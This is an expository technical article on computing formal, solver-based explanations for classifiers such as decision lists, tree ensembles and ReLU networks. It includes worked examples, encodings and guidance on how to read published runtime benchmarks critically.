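# How large a model can solver-based formal explanation handle? Reported benchmarks for decision lists, tree ensembles, binarized networks and ReLU networks

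## What a solver-based explanation is and how it is computed

Formal explainability is the branch of explainable AI that backs each explanation with a proof. A classifier takes a list of features, such as the entries on a loan application, and returns a class. A formal explanation is a subset of those features whose values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. The proof comes from a solver, a general-purpose program that decides whether a set of logical or arithmetic constraints has a solution.

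The more widely used explanation tools offer no such guarantee. LIME and SHAP fit a simpler model to the one being explained, and Anchor samples inputs to find features that seem to determine the prediction. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys the formal alternative and mentions an informal explanation that applied equally to a declined loan application and an approved one. Two research teams independently began work on formal explanations in the late 2010s, and Marques-Silva concedes that their first experiments raised doubts about practical use. A proof takes computing time, which increases with the size of the model, sometimes steeply.

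### Two kinds of explanation

Let a classifier κ map each point x = (x₁, …, xₘ) to one of K classes, and let v be the input to explain, with κ(v) = c. A set of features S is sufficient for the prediction if

for every point x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in S, then κ(x) = c.

An abductive explanation is a sufficient set of features that stops being sufficient if any one of them is removed. It explains why the model predicted a particular class. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) define it this way in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* and list the other names in use, prime-implicant explanation and sufficient reason.

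A contrastive explanation answers "why not another class?". It is a set of features T for which

there is a point x with xᵢ = vᵢ for all i outside T, and κ(x) ≠ c,

and from which, again, no feature can go. Freeing the features in T makes a different prediction possible. It does not make one certain, since some of the new values may leave the class as it was.

"For every point x" means every combination of values in the features' domains, including combinations that no real applicant or flower would have. This makes the guarantee strong, but it can also make explanations longer than a user would like, because the fixed features have to rule out unrealistic counterexamples too.

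Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva illustrate both definitions with three binary features and a classifier that returns 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1, or if x₃ is 1. The input (1, 0, 0) gets class 0. Its only abductive explanation is {x₂, x₃}, because the output is 0 whenever both are 0, whatever the value of x₁. It has two contrastive explanations, {x₂} and {x₃}, because changing either feature to 1 changes the output to 1.

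The example also shows that the two kinds of explanation determine each other. Every abductive explanation shares at least one feature with every contrastive one (*Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems*, 2023). Otherwise, the contrastive features could change the class while the abductive ones kept their values, which the abductive explanation guarantees cannot happen. The abductive explanations are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones (sets that contain at least one feature from each, and no longer do if any feature is removed), and the reverse also holds. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) derives this duality from an older result about contradictory formulas, which links the minimal sets of constraints that cause a contradiction to the minimal sets whose removal repairs it. Algorithms that list all explanations or look for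 the smallest one rely on this duality.

### What the solvers decide

A solver tests whether a set S is sufficient by searching for a counterexample. It receives constraints that fix the features in S to their values in v, describe how the model computes its output, and require a class other than c. The description of the model is called the encoding, and it translates the model into a form the solver can process. Any solution to these constraints is an input on which S fails. If there is no solution, S is sufficient. To prove this, the solver must rule out every possible input. The benchmarks use four kinds of solver, each exact given enough time.

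A SAT solver takes a Boolean formula written as clauses, each a set of true-or-false conditions joined by "or". It checks whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies every clause and, if so, returns that assignment. SAT suits models that reduce to yes-or-no tests and counting, such as decision lists (ordered if-then rules) and random forests whose trees each cast one vote.

MaxSAT adds an objective to SAT. Some clauses are hard, meaning that every solution must satisfy them, while other single conditions carry weights. The solver finds the solution with the greatest total weight of satisfied conditions. For a model that adds up real-valued scores, the weights can represent those scores, and the solver finds the input that gives a rival class its largest lead over the predicted class. If that largest lead is negative, the rival cannot win.

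An SMT solver handles Boolean logic and arithmetic together. Its input can include statements such as "if petal length is below 2.45, then r₁ = 0.42762", where r₁ is a real number, as well as sums and comparisons of such numbers. The solver decides whether all the statements can be true at once. A model's scores can remain numbers in this format, so the translation is short and direct.

A MILP solver minimises or maximises a linear expression subject to linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers, often 0 or 1. An explanation query requires only a feasibility check, which determines whether any point satisfies all the inequalities. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) encodes neural networks with ReLU units this way. A ReLU unit outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and a 0-or-1 variable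 for each unit records which case applies.

### Six trees and one feature

In *Rigorous Explanations for Tree Ensembles*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) print a complete model small enough to check by hand. They trained it with XGBoost, a common program for boosted trees, on the Iris data, where each flower has four measurements and belongs to one of three species. The model has six decision trees, two per species. In each tree, a flower goes through at most two yes-or-no tests and reaches a leaf with a score. The model adds the two scores for each species and predicts the species with the highest sum.

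One flower has sepal length 5.1, sepal width 3.5, petal length 1.4 and petal width 0.2. The model's scores are 0.72284 for setosa, −0.40355 for versicolor and −0.41645 for virginica, so it predicts setosa. Suppose we fix only the petal length and let the other three measurements take any value.

Both setosa trees test only whether petal length is below 2.45, so the setosa score stays at 0.42762 + 0.29522 = 0.72284. Both virginica trees send every petal shorter than 4.75 to a negative leaf, and the virginica score stays at −0.41645. Only the versicolor score can change with the other measurements. Its best leaves require a sepal width below 2.95 and a petal width below 1.7, and they yield 0.36131 + 0.27994 = 0.64125, which is 0.08159 less than the setosa score. Petal length alone is therefore a complete explanation, and the only abductive explanation for this flower. By duality, it is also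 the only contrastive explanation. For example, if the petal is lengthened to 4 and the other measurements stay the same, the model predicts versicolor.

The check can be done by hand because the trees distinguish so few cases. Their thresholds split petal length into five intervals and sepal width and petal width into two each, and no tree tests sepal length, so there are 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 combinations. Twenty features with five intervals each would give about 95 trillion, too many to list. The encoding determines how an ensemble is translated into clauses over such intervals.

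### The deletion algorithm

The standard method finds an abductive explanation by trying to do without each feature in turn.

1. Fix every feature at its value in v.
2. Free one feature.
3. Check with the solver whether the features that remain fixed still force the prediction.
4. If they do, leave the feature free for good. If they do not, fix it again for good.
5. Go on to the next feature, until each has had its turn.

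The features still fixed at the end form an abductive explanation. The run for the Iris flower follows, with leads calculated from the published leaf scores.

| Feature freed | Features still fixed | Versicolor's largest lead over setosa | Virginica's largest lead over setosa | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length | Sepal width, petal length, petal width | −1.12639 | −1.13929 | Stays free |
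| Sepal width | Petal length, petal width | −0.08159 | −1.13929 | Stays free |
| Petal length | Petal width | +1.05652 | No query needed | Fixed again |
| Petal width | Petal length | −0.08159 | −1.13929 | Stays free |

One pass is enough because sufficiency is monotone, meaning that an insufficient set stays insufficient when more features are removed. If the algorithm cannot free petal length while petal width is fixed, it also cannot free petal length after freeing petal width, so it does not need to check again.

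The order of the features affects which explanation the algorithm returns. The 2018 paper by Ignatiev and colleagues describes a model with two integer inputs that predicts 1 unless both are zero or below. For the input (3, 2), either integer suffices on its own, and the algorithm returns whichever it tries to free last. The result is always subset-minimal, but another explanation may have fewer features. Finding the smallest explanation is harder and can take exponentially many queries.

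To compute a contrastive explanation, the same loop instead starts with every feature free and tries fixing them one at a time, keeping each one fixed only if a different class is still reachable.

### Queries times time per query

With m features, the deletion algorithm makes m checks. A check can take more than one solver query when the model has several rival classes. In the MaxSAT method that Izza and colleagues describe, each query tests whether one rival can beat the predicted class. With K classes, a check succeeds only if all K − 1 rivals fail, and it stops at the first rival that can win. The Iris flower takes seven queries, out of a maximum of 4 × 2 = 8 for four features and two rivals. Izza and colleagues' SAT encoding for majority-vote forests includes the choice of rival in the formula, so each check needs only one query.

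This gives a simple cost model:

total time = number of queries × average time per query,

where the number of queries is at most m × (K − 1) if the encoding treats each rival separately, and m if it does not.

The number of queries grows with the number of input features and, in per-class encodings, with the number of classes. Adding trees or neurons does not change the number of queries but makes each one slower, because every tree or neuron adds constraints. More features also tend to slow each query, since they usually add thresholds and so make the encoding larger. The runtime formula uses an average time per query because some queries are harder than others, and because solvers that keep what they derived from earlier queries answer later ones faster. Methods that free features in batches or by binary search reduce the number of queries and leave the rest of the runtime formula unchanged.

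Two random forests from the benchmarks of Izza and colleagues show how much the second factor can matter. Both have 100 trees of depth at most 5. The sonar data has 60 features and 2 classes, and the karhunen data has 64 features and 10 classes. Computing an abductive explanation took 0.09 seconds on average for sonar and 2.78 seconds for karhunen. At one query per feature, that is about 1.5 milliseconds per query for sonar and 43 milliseconds for karhunen. Each karhunen query therefore took about 29 times as long, although the karhunen formula has only 3.4 times as many clauses (70,224 against 20,537).

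A method that makes fewer solver calls is not always faster. Izza and colleagues found that MaxSAT computed abductive explanations for boosted trees several times faster on average than SMT, although it made many more solver calls on a larger encoding. Running time also depends on the kind of explanation. *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* notes that an abductive explanation is harder than a contrastive one in terms of solver calls, and the 2026 experiments by Ignatiev and colleagues are consistent with that. Over 3,755 predictions by boosted trees, an abductive explanation took 1.529 seconds on average and a contrastive one took 0.783. The medians were only 0.266 and 0.184 seconds, so a minority of slow cases accounts for much of the mean.

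A single query can take exponential time in the worst case, because a model can encode any SAT problem. Marques-Silva proves this for majority-vote forests by converting a formula with n clauses into a forest. Each clause becomes a tree that votes 1 if the clause is true and 0 otherwise, and another n − 1 trees always vote 0. Class 1 wins only if all n clause trees vote for it, so deciding whether the forest ever predicts 1 also decides whether the formula has a solution. This decision problem is therefore NP-complete, and every known algorithm for such problems needs exponential time on some inputs. Confirming that a set of features is an abductive explanation involves two questions of this kind: whether no counterexample exists while those features are fixed, and whether freeing any one of them allows a counterexample.

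A forest trained on data need not be as contrived as the one in the proof. Modern SAT solvers also learn a new clause from each dead end, which helps them avoid similar dead ends later, and Marques-Silva reports that they routinely decide formulas with millions of variables and tens of millions of clauses. The largest random-forest formula in the benchmarks of Izza and colleagues has 44,523 variables and 88,696 clauses. Size alone is a poor predictor of solving time, though. On their boosted-tree benchmarks, the SMT solver took from 0.01 to 1,482 seconds to compute one abductive explanation, and its times varied widely even between inputs to the same model. The claim in Marques-Silva's survey that problems intractable in theory are "hardly ever" so in practice is too sweeping for explanations, since the survey also reports that existing algorithms for neural networks are inefficient on large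 models.

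## How to measure model size and read a reported runtime

Papers measure model size in different units, which makes it hard to find a published runtime for a model of about the same size as one's own. They also differ in the guarantee they prove, the runs they average over, and the machines and models they use. A comparison that ignores these differences can rank two methods in the wrong order.

### Which size

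Parameter count, the usual measure of model size, predicts solver time poorly, partly because the type of model matters more. In *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) sorts model classes by how hard it is to compute one explanation. For decision trees and naive Bayes classifiers (which combine one probability per feature), this takes only polynomial time, so it is feasible even for large models. Decision lists, random forests and boosted trees are hard to explain in theory but manageable in practice. Neural networks are hard to explain both in theory and in practice. A decision tree with a million nodes can therefore be easier to explain than a neural network with a few thousand weights.

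Parameter count is also a misleading way to compare neural networks with each other. The weights of a ReLU network are only coefficients in linear constraints. The solver spends its time deciding whether each ReLU's input is positive, which can require a case split. A fully connected layer from a 28 × 28 image to 100 units has 78,500 parameters and 100 ReLUs. A convolutional layer that applies 32 filters of 3 × 3 pixels at every position of the same image has only 320 parameters but 25,088 ReLUs, so it has about 250 times as many possible case splits. The number of ReLUs is only an upper limit on the splits, because a ReLU whose input keeps the same sign throughout the region under study needs none.

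| Model class | Size to look for | Why it affects the time per query |
|---|---|---|
| Decision list | Rules, and conditions per rule | A rule applies only if all earlier rules fail, and the clauses have to express this |
| Random forest with majority vote | Distinct tree paths, thresholds, classes | Paths and thresholds become clauses, and the solver has to compare vote counts between classes |
| Boosted trees, or forest with weighted vote | The same, plus the precision of the scores | Sums of real-valued scores are harder to express in clauses than counts |
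| Binarized network | Neurons, and inputs per neuron | Each neuron becomes a constraint that counts its active inputs |
| ReLU network | ReLUs with undecided sign | Each one can double the number of cases |

The number of trees in an ensemble is a poor measure of its size unless their depth is also given. Each path from the root of a tree to a leaf works like a rule, and Hu, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Efficient Explanations for Rule Ensembles*, measure an ensemble by its number of distinct paths. Two of their models classify MNIST images, which are 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits in ten classes. One has 700 boosted trees of depth at most 4, and the other has 200 of depth at most 6. A tree of depth 4 has at most 16 leaves and a tree of depth 6 has at most 64, so the two models have similar numbers of distinct paths, 10,145 and 10,444. Computing an explanation with MaxSAT also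 takes a similar time on average, 2,853 seconds for the first model and 3,025 for the second.

The number of input features and the number of classes matter separately from the size of the trees. Izza and colleagues' majority-vote forest for the banknote data has 2,772 nodes and 4 features, and an abductive explanation took 0.02 seconds. Their forest for the ann-thyroid data has fewer nodes, 2,192, but 21 features, and an explanation took 0.13 seconds. The time per feature is nearly the same, at about 5 and 6 milliseconds. More classes also make the formula larger. A five-class forest with 3,860 nodes needed 20,081 variables, while a two-class forest with 4,420 nodes needed 11,007.

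Variable and clause counts describe a formula, and one model can produce very different formulas. For the MNIST model with 90 trees per class, Hu and colleagues' MaxSAT encoding has 42,684 variables. Their SAT encoding has 838,989 if it keeps two decimals of each score, because it needs clauses to add and compare the scores, whereas in MaxSAT the objective does this. With one decimal, the SAT encoding still has 119,091 variables, almost three times as many as MaxSAT, yet it was far faster. Variable and clause counts are therefore useful only for comparing models under the same encoding.

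### Which guarantee

The definitions of abductive and contrastive explanations cover the whole input space, but much recent work on neural networks proves a weaker result, which holds only when each freed feature stays within a perturbation radius ε of its original value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.25, a grey pixel at 0.5 can vary between 0.25 and 0.75 but cannot turn black or white.

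De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, use this radius to explain a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs. That figure does not show that anyone can explain such a network over its whole input space. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Trustable Explainable AI*, sees no observable improvement in whole-space explanations for neural networks since the first experiments in 2019. Runtimes at different radii are not comparable, even for the same network, because a larger region contains more potential counterexamples and usually leaves more ReLUs undecided.

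Timeouts can also leave unnecessary features in an explanation. When a query times out, the solver has neither proved that the feature is unnecessary nor found a counterexample, so methods usually keep it. The explanation still guarantees the prediction, but it may not be minimal. In a nine-feature example by De Palma and colleagues, two of the three features in the explanation are there only because of timeouts. A short time limit can also make a method look fast, because m features with a limit of t seconds each take at most m × t seconds in total, however hard the model is. To judge such a runtime, a reader also needs to know how many of the explanation's features were kept because the solver found a counterexample.

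Rounding can change which model the guarantee applies to. The SAT encoding of Hu and colleagues accepts only whole numbers, so they round each score to one or two decimals and scale it up. The solver therefore analyzes the rounded model. On the MNIST boosted trees, rounding changed test accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, but two models with the same accuracy can still disagree on individual inputs, and a formal explanation is a statement about every input. Anyone who wants the guarantee to hold for the model in use would have to deploy the rounded version.

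### Which average

Hu and colleagues tried each method on 100 MNIST images per model and averaged the runtimes of the runs that finished. On the model with 90 trees per class, which has 12,852 distinct paths, the two-decimal SAT encoding finished only 2 of the 100 images, averaging 2,441 seconds. MaxSAT finished all 100, averaging 4,448 seconds. The 1.8-fold difference doesn't show that SAT is faster, because its average leaves out the 98 images it didn't finish.

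An unfinished run took at least as long as the time limit. If each of the 98 unfinished SAT runs counts as 7,200 seconds, the average becomes

(2 × 2,440.89 + 98 × 7,200) / 100 ≈ 7,105 seconds.

This is a lower bound because the runs were stopped before they finished, so SAT with two decimals is at least 1.6 times slower than MaxSAT on this model.

Hu and colleagues are aware of the problem, so they mark methods that finished fewer than 60 images and leave them out when they summarise the results. The problem still occurs for their model with 20 trees per class, which means the threshold is too low.

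| Boosted-tree model | Method | Images finished | Average over finished runs | Average with unfinished runs counted as 7,200 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 trees per class, depth 4 | SAT, two decimals | 2 of 100 | 2,441 s | 7,105 s |
| 90 trees per class, depth 4 | MaxSAT | 100 of 100 | 4,448 s | 4,448 s |
| 20 trees per class, depth 6 | SAT, two decimals | 68 of 100 | 2,278 s | 3,853 s |
| 20 trees per class, depth 6 | MaxSAT | 100 of 100 | 3,025 s | 3,025 s |

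The order of the two methods reverses on both models. A median is safer when more than half of the runs finish, because it does not depend on how long the unfinished runs would have taken. For the same reason, it does not show how slow the worst cases are. A plot of how many runs finished within a given time, which Hu and colleagues also provide, contains more information than either figure.

The time limit needs checking. Hu and colleagues give it as 1,800 seconds in their description of the experiment and as 7,200 seconds in the results table. The table contains times of up to 7,198 seconds, so the longer limit must have applied. On the model with 90 trees per class, the fastest run took 2,167 seconds with SAT and 2,387 with MaxSAT, so neither method would have explained any image under the shorter limit.

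An average over many datasets can also hide large differences between models. Hu and colleagues report a mean of 0.72 seconds for MaxSAT on boosted trees over 21 tabular datasets, but the models range from 2 to 3,816 distinct paths and the slowest explanation took 13.58 seconds. For a model near the top of that range, the result on the most similar dataset is a better guide than the mean.

### Machines, encoding time and the choice of models

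Many of the published times were measured on laptops. Hu and colleagues used a MacBook Pro with an M4 processor and 24 GB of memory. Izza and colleagues used an older MacBook Pro with a dual-core 2.3 GHz processor and 8 GB, and allowed 300 seconds per explanation, or 600 seconds for a smallest contrastive explanation. A server would be faster, but it could not handle much larger models if query times grow exponentially with model size. For example, if the time doubles with every ten trees, a machine ten times as fast could handle only about 33 more trees in the same time.

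The choice of solver can affect runtime as much as the machine does. Izza and colleagues ran their SMT encoding with Z3. They also tried CPLEX, a MILP solver, but it was so much slower that they left it out of the results. Both groups used Glucose 3, a SAT solver from 2013, so a newer solver might improve on their times.

A reported runtime may or may not include the time taken to build the formula. Hu and colleagues describe their figures as the time for extracting an explanation and do not specify whether this covers encoding, although their pseudocode places encoding inside the extraction procedure. The difference hardly matters for a query that takes thousands of seconds, but when a query takes a hundredth of a second, writing out the clauses could easily take longer than solving it. The encoding of the trees is the same for every input, so a bank that explains thousands of decisions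 by one model can build it once and reuse it, while a person who wants a single explanation has to wait for the full encoding.

Researchers also tend to choose models that their methods can handle. For each tabular dataset, Hu and colleagues chose the ensemble with the fewest distinct paths among those that reached 95% test accuracy, or the most accurate one if none did. On MNIST they capped the models at 20,000 paths because of the limits of the existing MaxSAT method. Izza and colleagues tried between 30 and 200 trees and chose 100 for majority-vote forests because that gave the best accuracy, but they kept the trees to a depth of 3 to 6. Random forests in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, have no depth limit by default, so they can have far more paths.

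Scikit-learn's forests also use a different voting rule from the benchmark models. They average the class probabilities from their trees, and Izza and colleagues had to modify the training code so that each tree casts one vote. Their times for majority-vote forests therefore do not apply to an ordinary scikit-learn forest, whose averaging counts as a weighted vote.

With neural networks, the training method can have a similar effect. The 230,000-ReLU network of De Palma and colleagues comes from research on certified training, which trains networks so that a verifier can prove their predictions stable. An ordinary network of the same size would probably have more undecided ReLUs and take longer to explain.

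### Whether the output is correct

A fast runtime is of little use if the explanations are wrong, and in formal explainability the proof is the main reason to accept the extra computation. In *Trustable Explainable AI*, Marques-Silva notes that the guarantees only matter if someone can check the software for bugs. The best-documented case concerns PyXAI, a Python library that explains decision trees, random forests and boosted trees. In *PyXAI*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues present the library's explanations as faithful because it works directly from the model.

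*Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers* (Huang, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2025) tested the output of the PyXAI library against the formal definitions. It counted explanations that do not guarantee the prediction separately from those that do but contain a redundant feature. It found both kinds, and also found redundant features in contrastive explanations. Izza and colleagues summarise the result as incorrect or redundant explanations for majority-vote forests and boosted trees.

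In their reply, *About the paper "Uncovering Bugs in Formal Explainers"*, PyXAI's developers acknowledge a bug in how PyXAI handled forests with two classes. When both classes received the same number of votes, PyXAI broke the tie incorrectly and sometimes returned an explanation that did not guarantee the prediction. The developers consider such cases infrequent and have fixed the bug in a new release. A tie requires an even number of trees, so the bug did not affect forests with an odd number.

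There were many more redundant explanations, but the developers reject this criticism. PyXAI builds explanations from the conditions in the trees, such as "A > 5", whereas the validation study uses whole features and their exact values. In the developers' example, with a number A and a yes-or-no feature B, the prediction is positive if A is above 5 and at most 30, or if A is above 5 and B is false. For the input A = 25 with B false, fixing A at 25 is enough, so a feature-based explanation contains only A. There are two minimal explanations built from conditions, "A > 5 and A ≤ 30" and "A > 5 and B is false". The validation study counts the second as redundant because it involves B, but both of its conditions are needed to guarantee a positive prediction.

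The developers also object that the study ran PyXAI without its domain theory, the set of rules that link conditions (for example, if A is above 30, it is also above 5). Without these rules, a solver can base an explanation on combinations of conditions that no input can satisfy. The developers report that with the rules switched on, PyXAI gives correct answers on the two contrastive examples that the study presents as errors.

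The difference in definitions is a reasonable defence against the charge of redundancy, but not against the charge that an abductive explanation fails to guarantee the prediction. If a set of true conditions forces the prediction, then fixing the features in those conditions forces it too, so such a failure is an error under both definitions. Neither side is neutral, since the study comes from researchers who develop competing explainers and the reply comes from the developers of PyXAI. The 2026 papers by Izza and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues both cite the study as their reason for leaving PyXAI out, so neither contains timings for the main alternative tool.

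The solver an explainer relies on can also be wrong. In *MaxSAT Fuzzing and Delta Debugging*, Paxian tested MaxSAT solvers on many generated inputs and found crashes, incorrect bounds on the optimum and a serious error in a solver that was supposed to certify its answers. An incorrect bound could lead an explainer to conclude that a rival class cannot win when it can. The organisers of the 2024 MaxSAT Evaluation, a solver competition, made the resulting test suite mandatory, which helped cut the average failure rate by more than half.

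A user can check an explanation with s features by running s + 1 tests, ideally with a different encoding and solver. One tests whether the set guarantees the prediction, and the other s test whether each feature is necessary. Necessity is easy to confirm, because each of these s tests should produce a counterexample that the user can run through the original model. The guarantee is harder to confirm, because it depends on there being no counterexample. Some SAT solvers can write a proof for a separate program to check, but that proof covers only the formula, so it would not reveal a mistake in translating the model into clauses.

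## Decision lists explained with a SAT solver

A decision list is an ordered series of if-then rules. The model checks them from the top and predicts the class of the first rule whose conditions all hold. The last rule, the default, has no conditions, so every input gets a prediction. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2021), in *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists*, give a short example with five features, each of which can be 0, 1 or 2:

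1. If x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 1, predict negative.
2. Otherwise, if x₃ ≠ 1, predict positive.
3. Otherwise, predict negative.

### Why a readable model is hard to explain

Although each rule is easy to read, the conditions of the matching rule are sometimes not enough to explain a prediction. For example, the input (0, 1, 0, 1, 1) matches rule 2, whose only condition concerns x₃. Fixing x₃ at 0 does not guarantee a positive prediction, because rule 1 would match first if x₁ changed to 1. The abductive explanation is therefore {x₁, x₃}.

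The matching rule can also contain more conditions than the explanation needs. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva write the function "(x₁ and x₂) or (x₃ and x₄)" as a list of eight rules. The input (1, 0, 1, 1) matches a rule with four conditions, although x₃ = 1 and x₄ = 1 are enough to guarantee the prediction. An explanation may even have nothing in common with the matching rule. In the three-rule list, the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) matches rule 1, which does not include x₃. But x₃ = 1 alone is sufficient, because it rules out rule 2 and the other two rules predict negative.

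To prove that a set of features is sufficient, a solver has to show that no rule for another class can match first. A rule matches first only if every earlier rule fails, and a rule with several conditions can fail in several ways. If ten earlier rules have three conditions each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 ways to pick one failing condition from each.

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in the worst case. They convert a Boolean formula into a model, as in the proof for majority-vote forests. Each clause becomes a rule that predicts negative when the clause is false, and the default rule predicts positive. They also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can find an abductive explanation for every decision list unless P = NP.

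A single decision tree has no such problem, because each leaf has its own path and no path depends on the failure of another. Marques-Silva's survey describes a simple method that finds which features of the input conflict with each path to a different class, then chooses a minimal set of features that includes at least one from each path's conflicts. In its example, three paths lead to the other class, and the conflicting features are {x₃}, {x₅} and {x₂, x₅}. The explanation is {x₃, x₅}, since fixing both features blocks all three paths. The method takes polynomial time and needs no solver. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2022) reports negligible running time on every tree tested.

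### The encoding, clause by clause

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva explain decision lists with a SAT solver. For a list that predicts class c for the input v, their formula has three parts.

The first part describes the features. Each feature value gets a Boolean variable, such as "x₁ = 1". One clause per feature requires at least one of its values to hold, and another clause for each pair of values prevents both from holding. A feature with d values therefore needs 1 + d(d − 1)/2 clauses.

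The second part requires a class other than c. Let Lⱼ mean that all conditions of rule j hold. For every rule k that predicts c, the formula includes the constraint

not Lₖ, or L₁, or L₂, …, or Lₖ₋₁.

In other words, either rule k doesn't match or an earlier rule does, so rule k cannot decide the prediction. If the default rule predicts c, its constraint requires at least one of the other rules to match. Together, these constraints allow only inputs that the decision list assigns to a class other than c. Lⱼ can combine several conditions, so it can't always go into a clause as a single literal. The usual remedy is to add a variable tⱼ and a few clauses that make tⱼ true exactly when Lⱼ is.

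The third part has one clause per feature, xᵢ = vᵢ, which fixes that feature at its value in the input. The deletion algorithm removes and restores only these clauses. With all of them present, the formula has no solution, because the list predicts c for v.

Take the three-rule list and the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), which it classifies as negative. Write a for "x₁ = 1", b for "x₂ = 1" and c₃ for "x₃ = 1". Rule 1 and the default predict negative, so each contributes a constraint:

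- Rule 1 must fail: (not a or not b).
- Rule 1 or rule 2 must match: (a and b) or not c₃. As clauses, this becomes (a or not c₃) and (b or not c₃).

The deletion algorithm first frees x₁. Since x₃ is still fixed at 1, the last two clauses force a and b to be true, which contradicts the first clause. The solver finds no counterexample, so x₁ stays free. The same contradiction arises when the algorithm frees x₂, so x₂ stays free too. When it frees x₃, the solver finds a solution with a and c₃ both false, for example (0, 1, 0, 1, 1), which the list classifies as positive. The algorithm therefore fixes x₃ again. No rule tests x₄ or x₅, so both stay free, and the explanation is {x₃}.

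In the reverse order, the algorithm reaches x₃ while x₁ and x₂ are still fixed. Those two alone contradict the first clause, so the algorithm leaves x₃ free and returns {x₁, x₂}. The only abductive explanations are {x₃} and {x₁, x₂}, so by duality the contrastive explanations are {x₁, x₃} and {x₂, x₃}.

The encoding is simple, but its total length grows roughly with the square of the number of rules, because the constraint for each rule lists every earlier rule. Marques-Silva's survey gives a more compact version that starts from the rules for other classes. One of these rules must match, and every rule before it that predicts c must fail. In the example, only rule 2 predicts positive, which leaves two clauses, (not c₃) and (not a or not b). Ignatiev and Marques-Silva also tried a more structured encoding with extra variables, but their initial experiments showed no significant gain.

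### Three ways to list every explanation

Their benchmark goes further than finding one explanation per input and lists all of them, by three methods.

The direct method lists contrastive explanations by finding one, adding a clause that blocks it, and repeating until none remain. The added clauses accumulate, which can slow the solver when an input has many explanations.

The other two methods use hitting sets. To find abductive explanations, a MaxSAT solver computes a smallest set of features that includes at least one from every contrastive explanation found so far. A SAT solver then checks whether this set is sufficient. If it is, the set is an abductive explanation and needs no further reduction. If not, the program extracts a new contrastive explanation from the counterexample, reduces it to a minimal set, and adds it to the collection. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the search can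 go as follows.

| Proposed set | Is it sufficient? | What the step adds |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | No | Contrastive explanation {x₁, x₃} |
| {x₁} | No | Contrastive explanation {x₂, x₃} |
| {x₃} | Yes | Abductive explanation {x₃} |
| {x₁, x₂} | Yes | Abductive explanation {x₁, x₂} |

No other minimal hitting set exists, so the search ends having found all explanations of both kinds. The third method swaps the roles, so it proposes contrastive explanations and must reduce the abductive ones it finds.

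### The benchmark

Ignatiev and Marques-Silva took 72 datasets from two public collections and from earlier studies of explainability and fairness. They split each dataset into five parts and trained five decision lists, leaving out a different part each time, for 360 lists in total. They trained the lists with CN2, a heuristic rule learner, as implemented in the Python toolkit Orange. They then enumerated every explanation for every row of the full dataset, using the SAT solver Glucose 3 on a quad-core MacBook Pro. The limits were 4 GB of memory and, for each list, 1,800 seconds for all rows together.

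| Measure | Smallest | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in a list | 6 | 2,055 |
| Conditions in a list | 6 | 6,754 |
| Variables in the formula | 7 | 15,340 |
| Clauses in the formula | 9 | 3,932,987 |
| Abductive explanations per dataset | 16 | 72,838 |
| Contrastive explanations per dataset | 23 | 248,825 |

All three methods finished on all 360 lists. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva describe the time for one explanation as negligible but give no figure. One run listed 72,838 abductive explanations within the 1,800-second limit, so it averaged less than 25 milliseconds per explanation.

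The hitting-set search for abductive explanations performed best overall, and the search for contrastive explanations was a little slower. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva attribute the difference to the reduction step, which is harder for abductive explanations. The direct method was the fastest on most lists but slower on others, possibly because it accumulates blocking clauses. Someone who wants only contrastive explanations could reasonably start with the direct method and switch if it slows down.

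Most inputs had a single abductive explanation and many more contrastive ones. The average abductive explanation had between 1 and 15.8 features, depending on the dataset, while the average contrastive explanation had at most 2.8. An explanation with 15 features is hard for a person to use, even if the solver finds it quickly.

Yu, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) timed explanations of CN2 decision lists in *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True*. They trained the lists on 62 versions of 24 datasets, with numeric features cut into four, five or six intervals, and computed up to 20 smallest explanations for each test input. An abductive explanation took 2 milliseconds on average and a contrastive one took 1. For boosted trees on the same data, the averages were 80 and 97 milliseconds, although those runs used an SMT solver rather than the faster MaxSAT method. All these figures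 spread the computing time over several explanations of the same input, so a single explanation could take longer than the average.

The informal tools were far slower than the SAT-based method on the same lists. LIME and Anchor each averaged 3.8 seconds per explanation, and SHAP averaged 42.6. Only 6% of LIME's explanations, 24% of Anchor's and 49% of SHAP's were correct by the formal definitions.

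Yu and colleagues also shortened abductive explanations by adding to the formula rules that relate features, such as "if the relationship is husband, the status is married". They extracted these rules from the training data, and the solver ignores counterexamples that break them. On the Adult census data, the average smallest abductive explanation for a decision list shrank from 7.46 features to 3.65. Across all datasets, the average time for an abductive explanation fell from 2 milliseconds to 1. Contrastive explanations became longer, and their average time rose from 1 millisecond to 2. The shorter explanations hold only for inputs that obey the extracted rules, which were about 99% accurate on test data.

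### Where the evidence stops

Since no run timed out, the benchmark does not show at what list size the method becomes too slow. It supports using a SAT solver on lists of up to about 2,000 short rules. A list with 20,000 rules might also be manageable, but the encoding grows quadratically, so the rule constraints would be about 100 times longer, and the effect on solving time is unknown. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva report only the range of list lengths, so it is also unclear how many of the 360 lists were near the maximum length.

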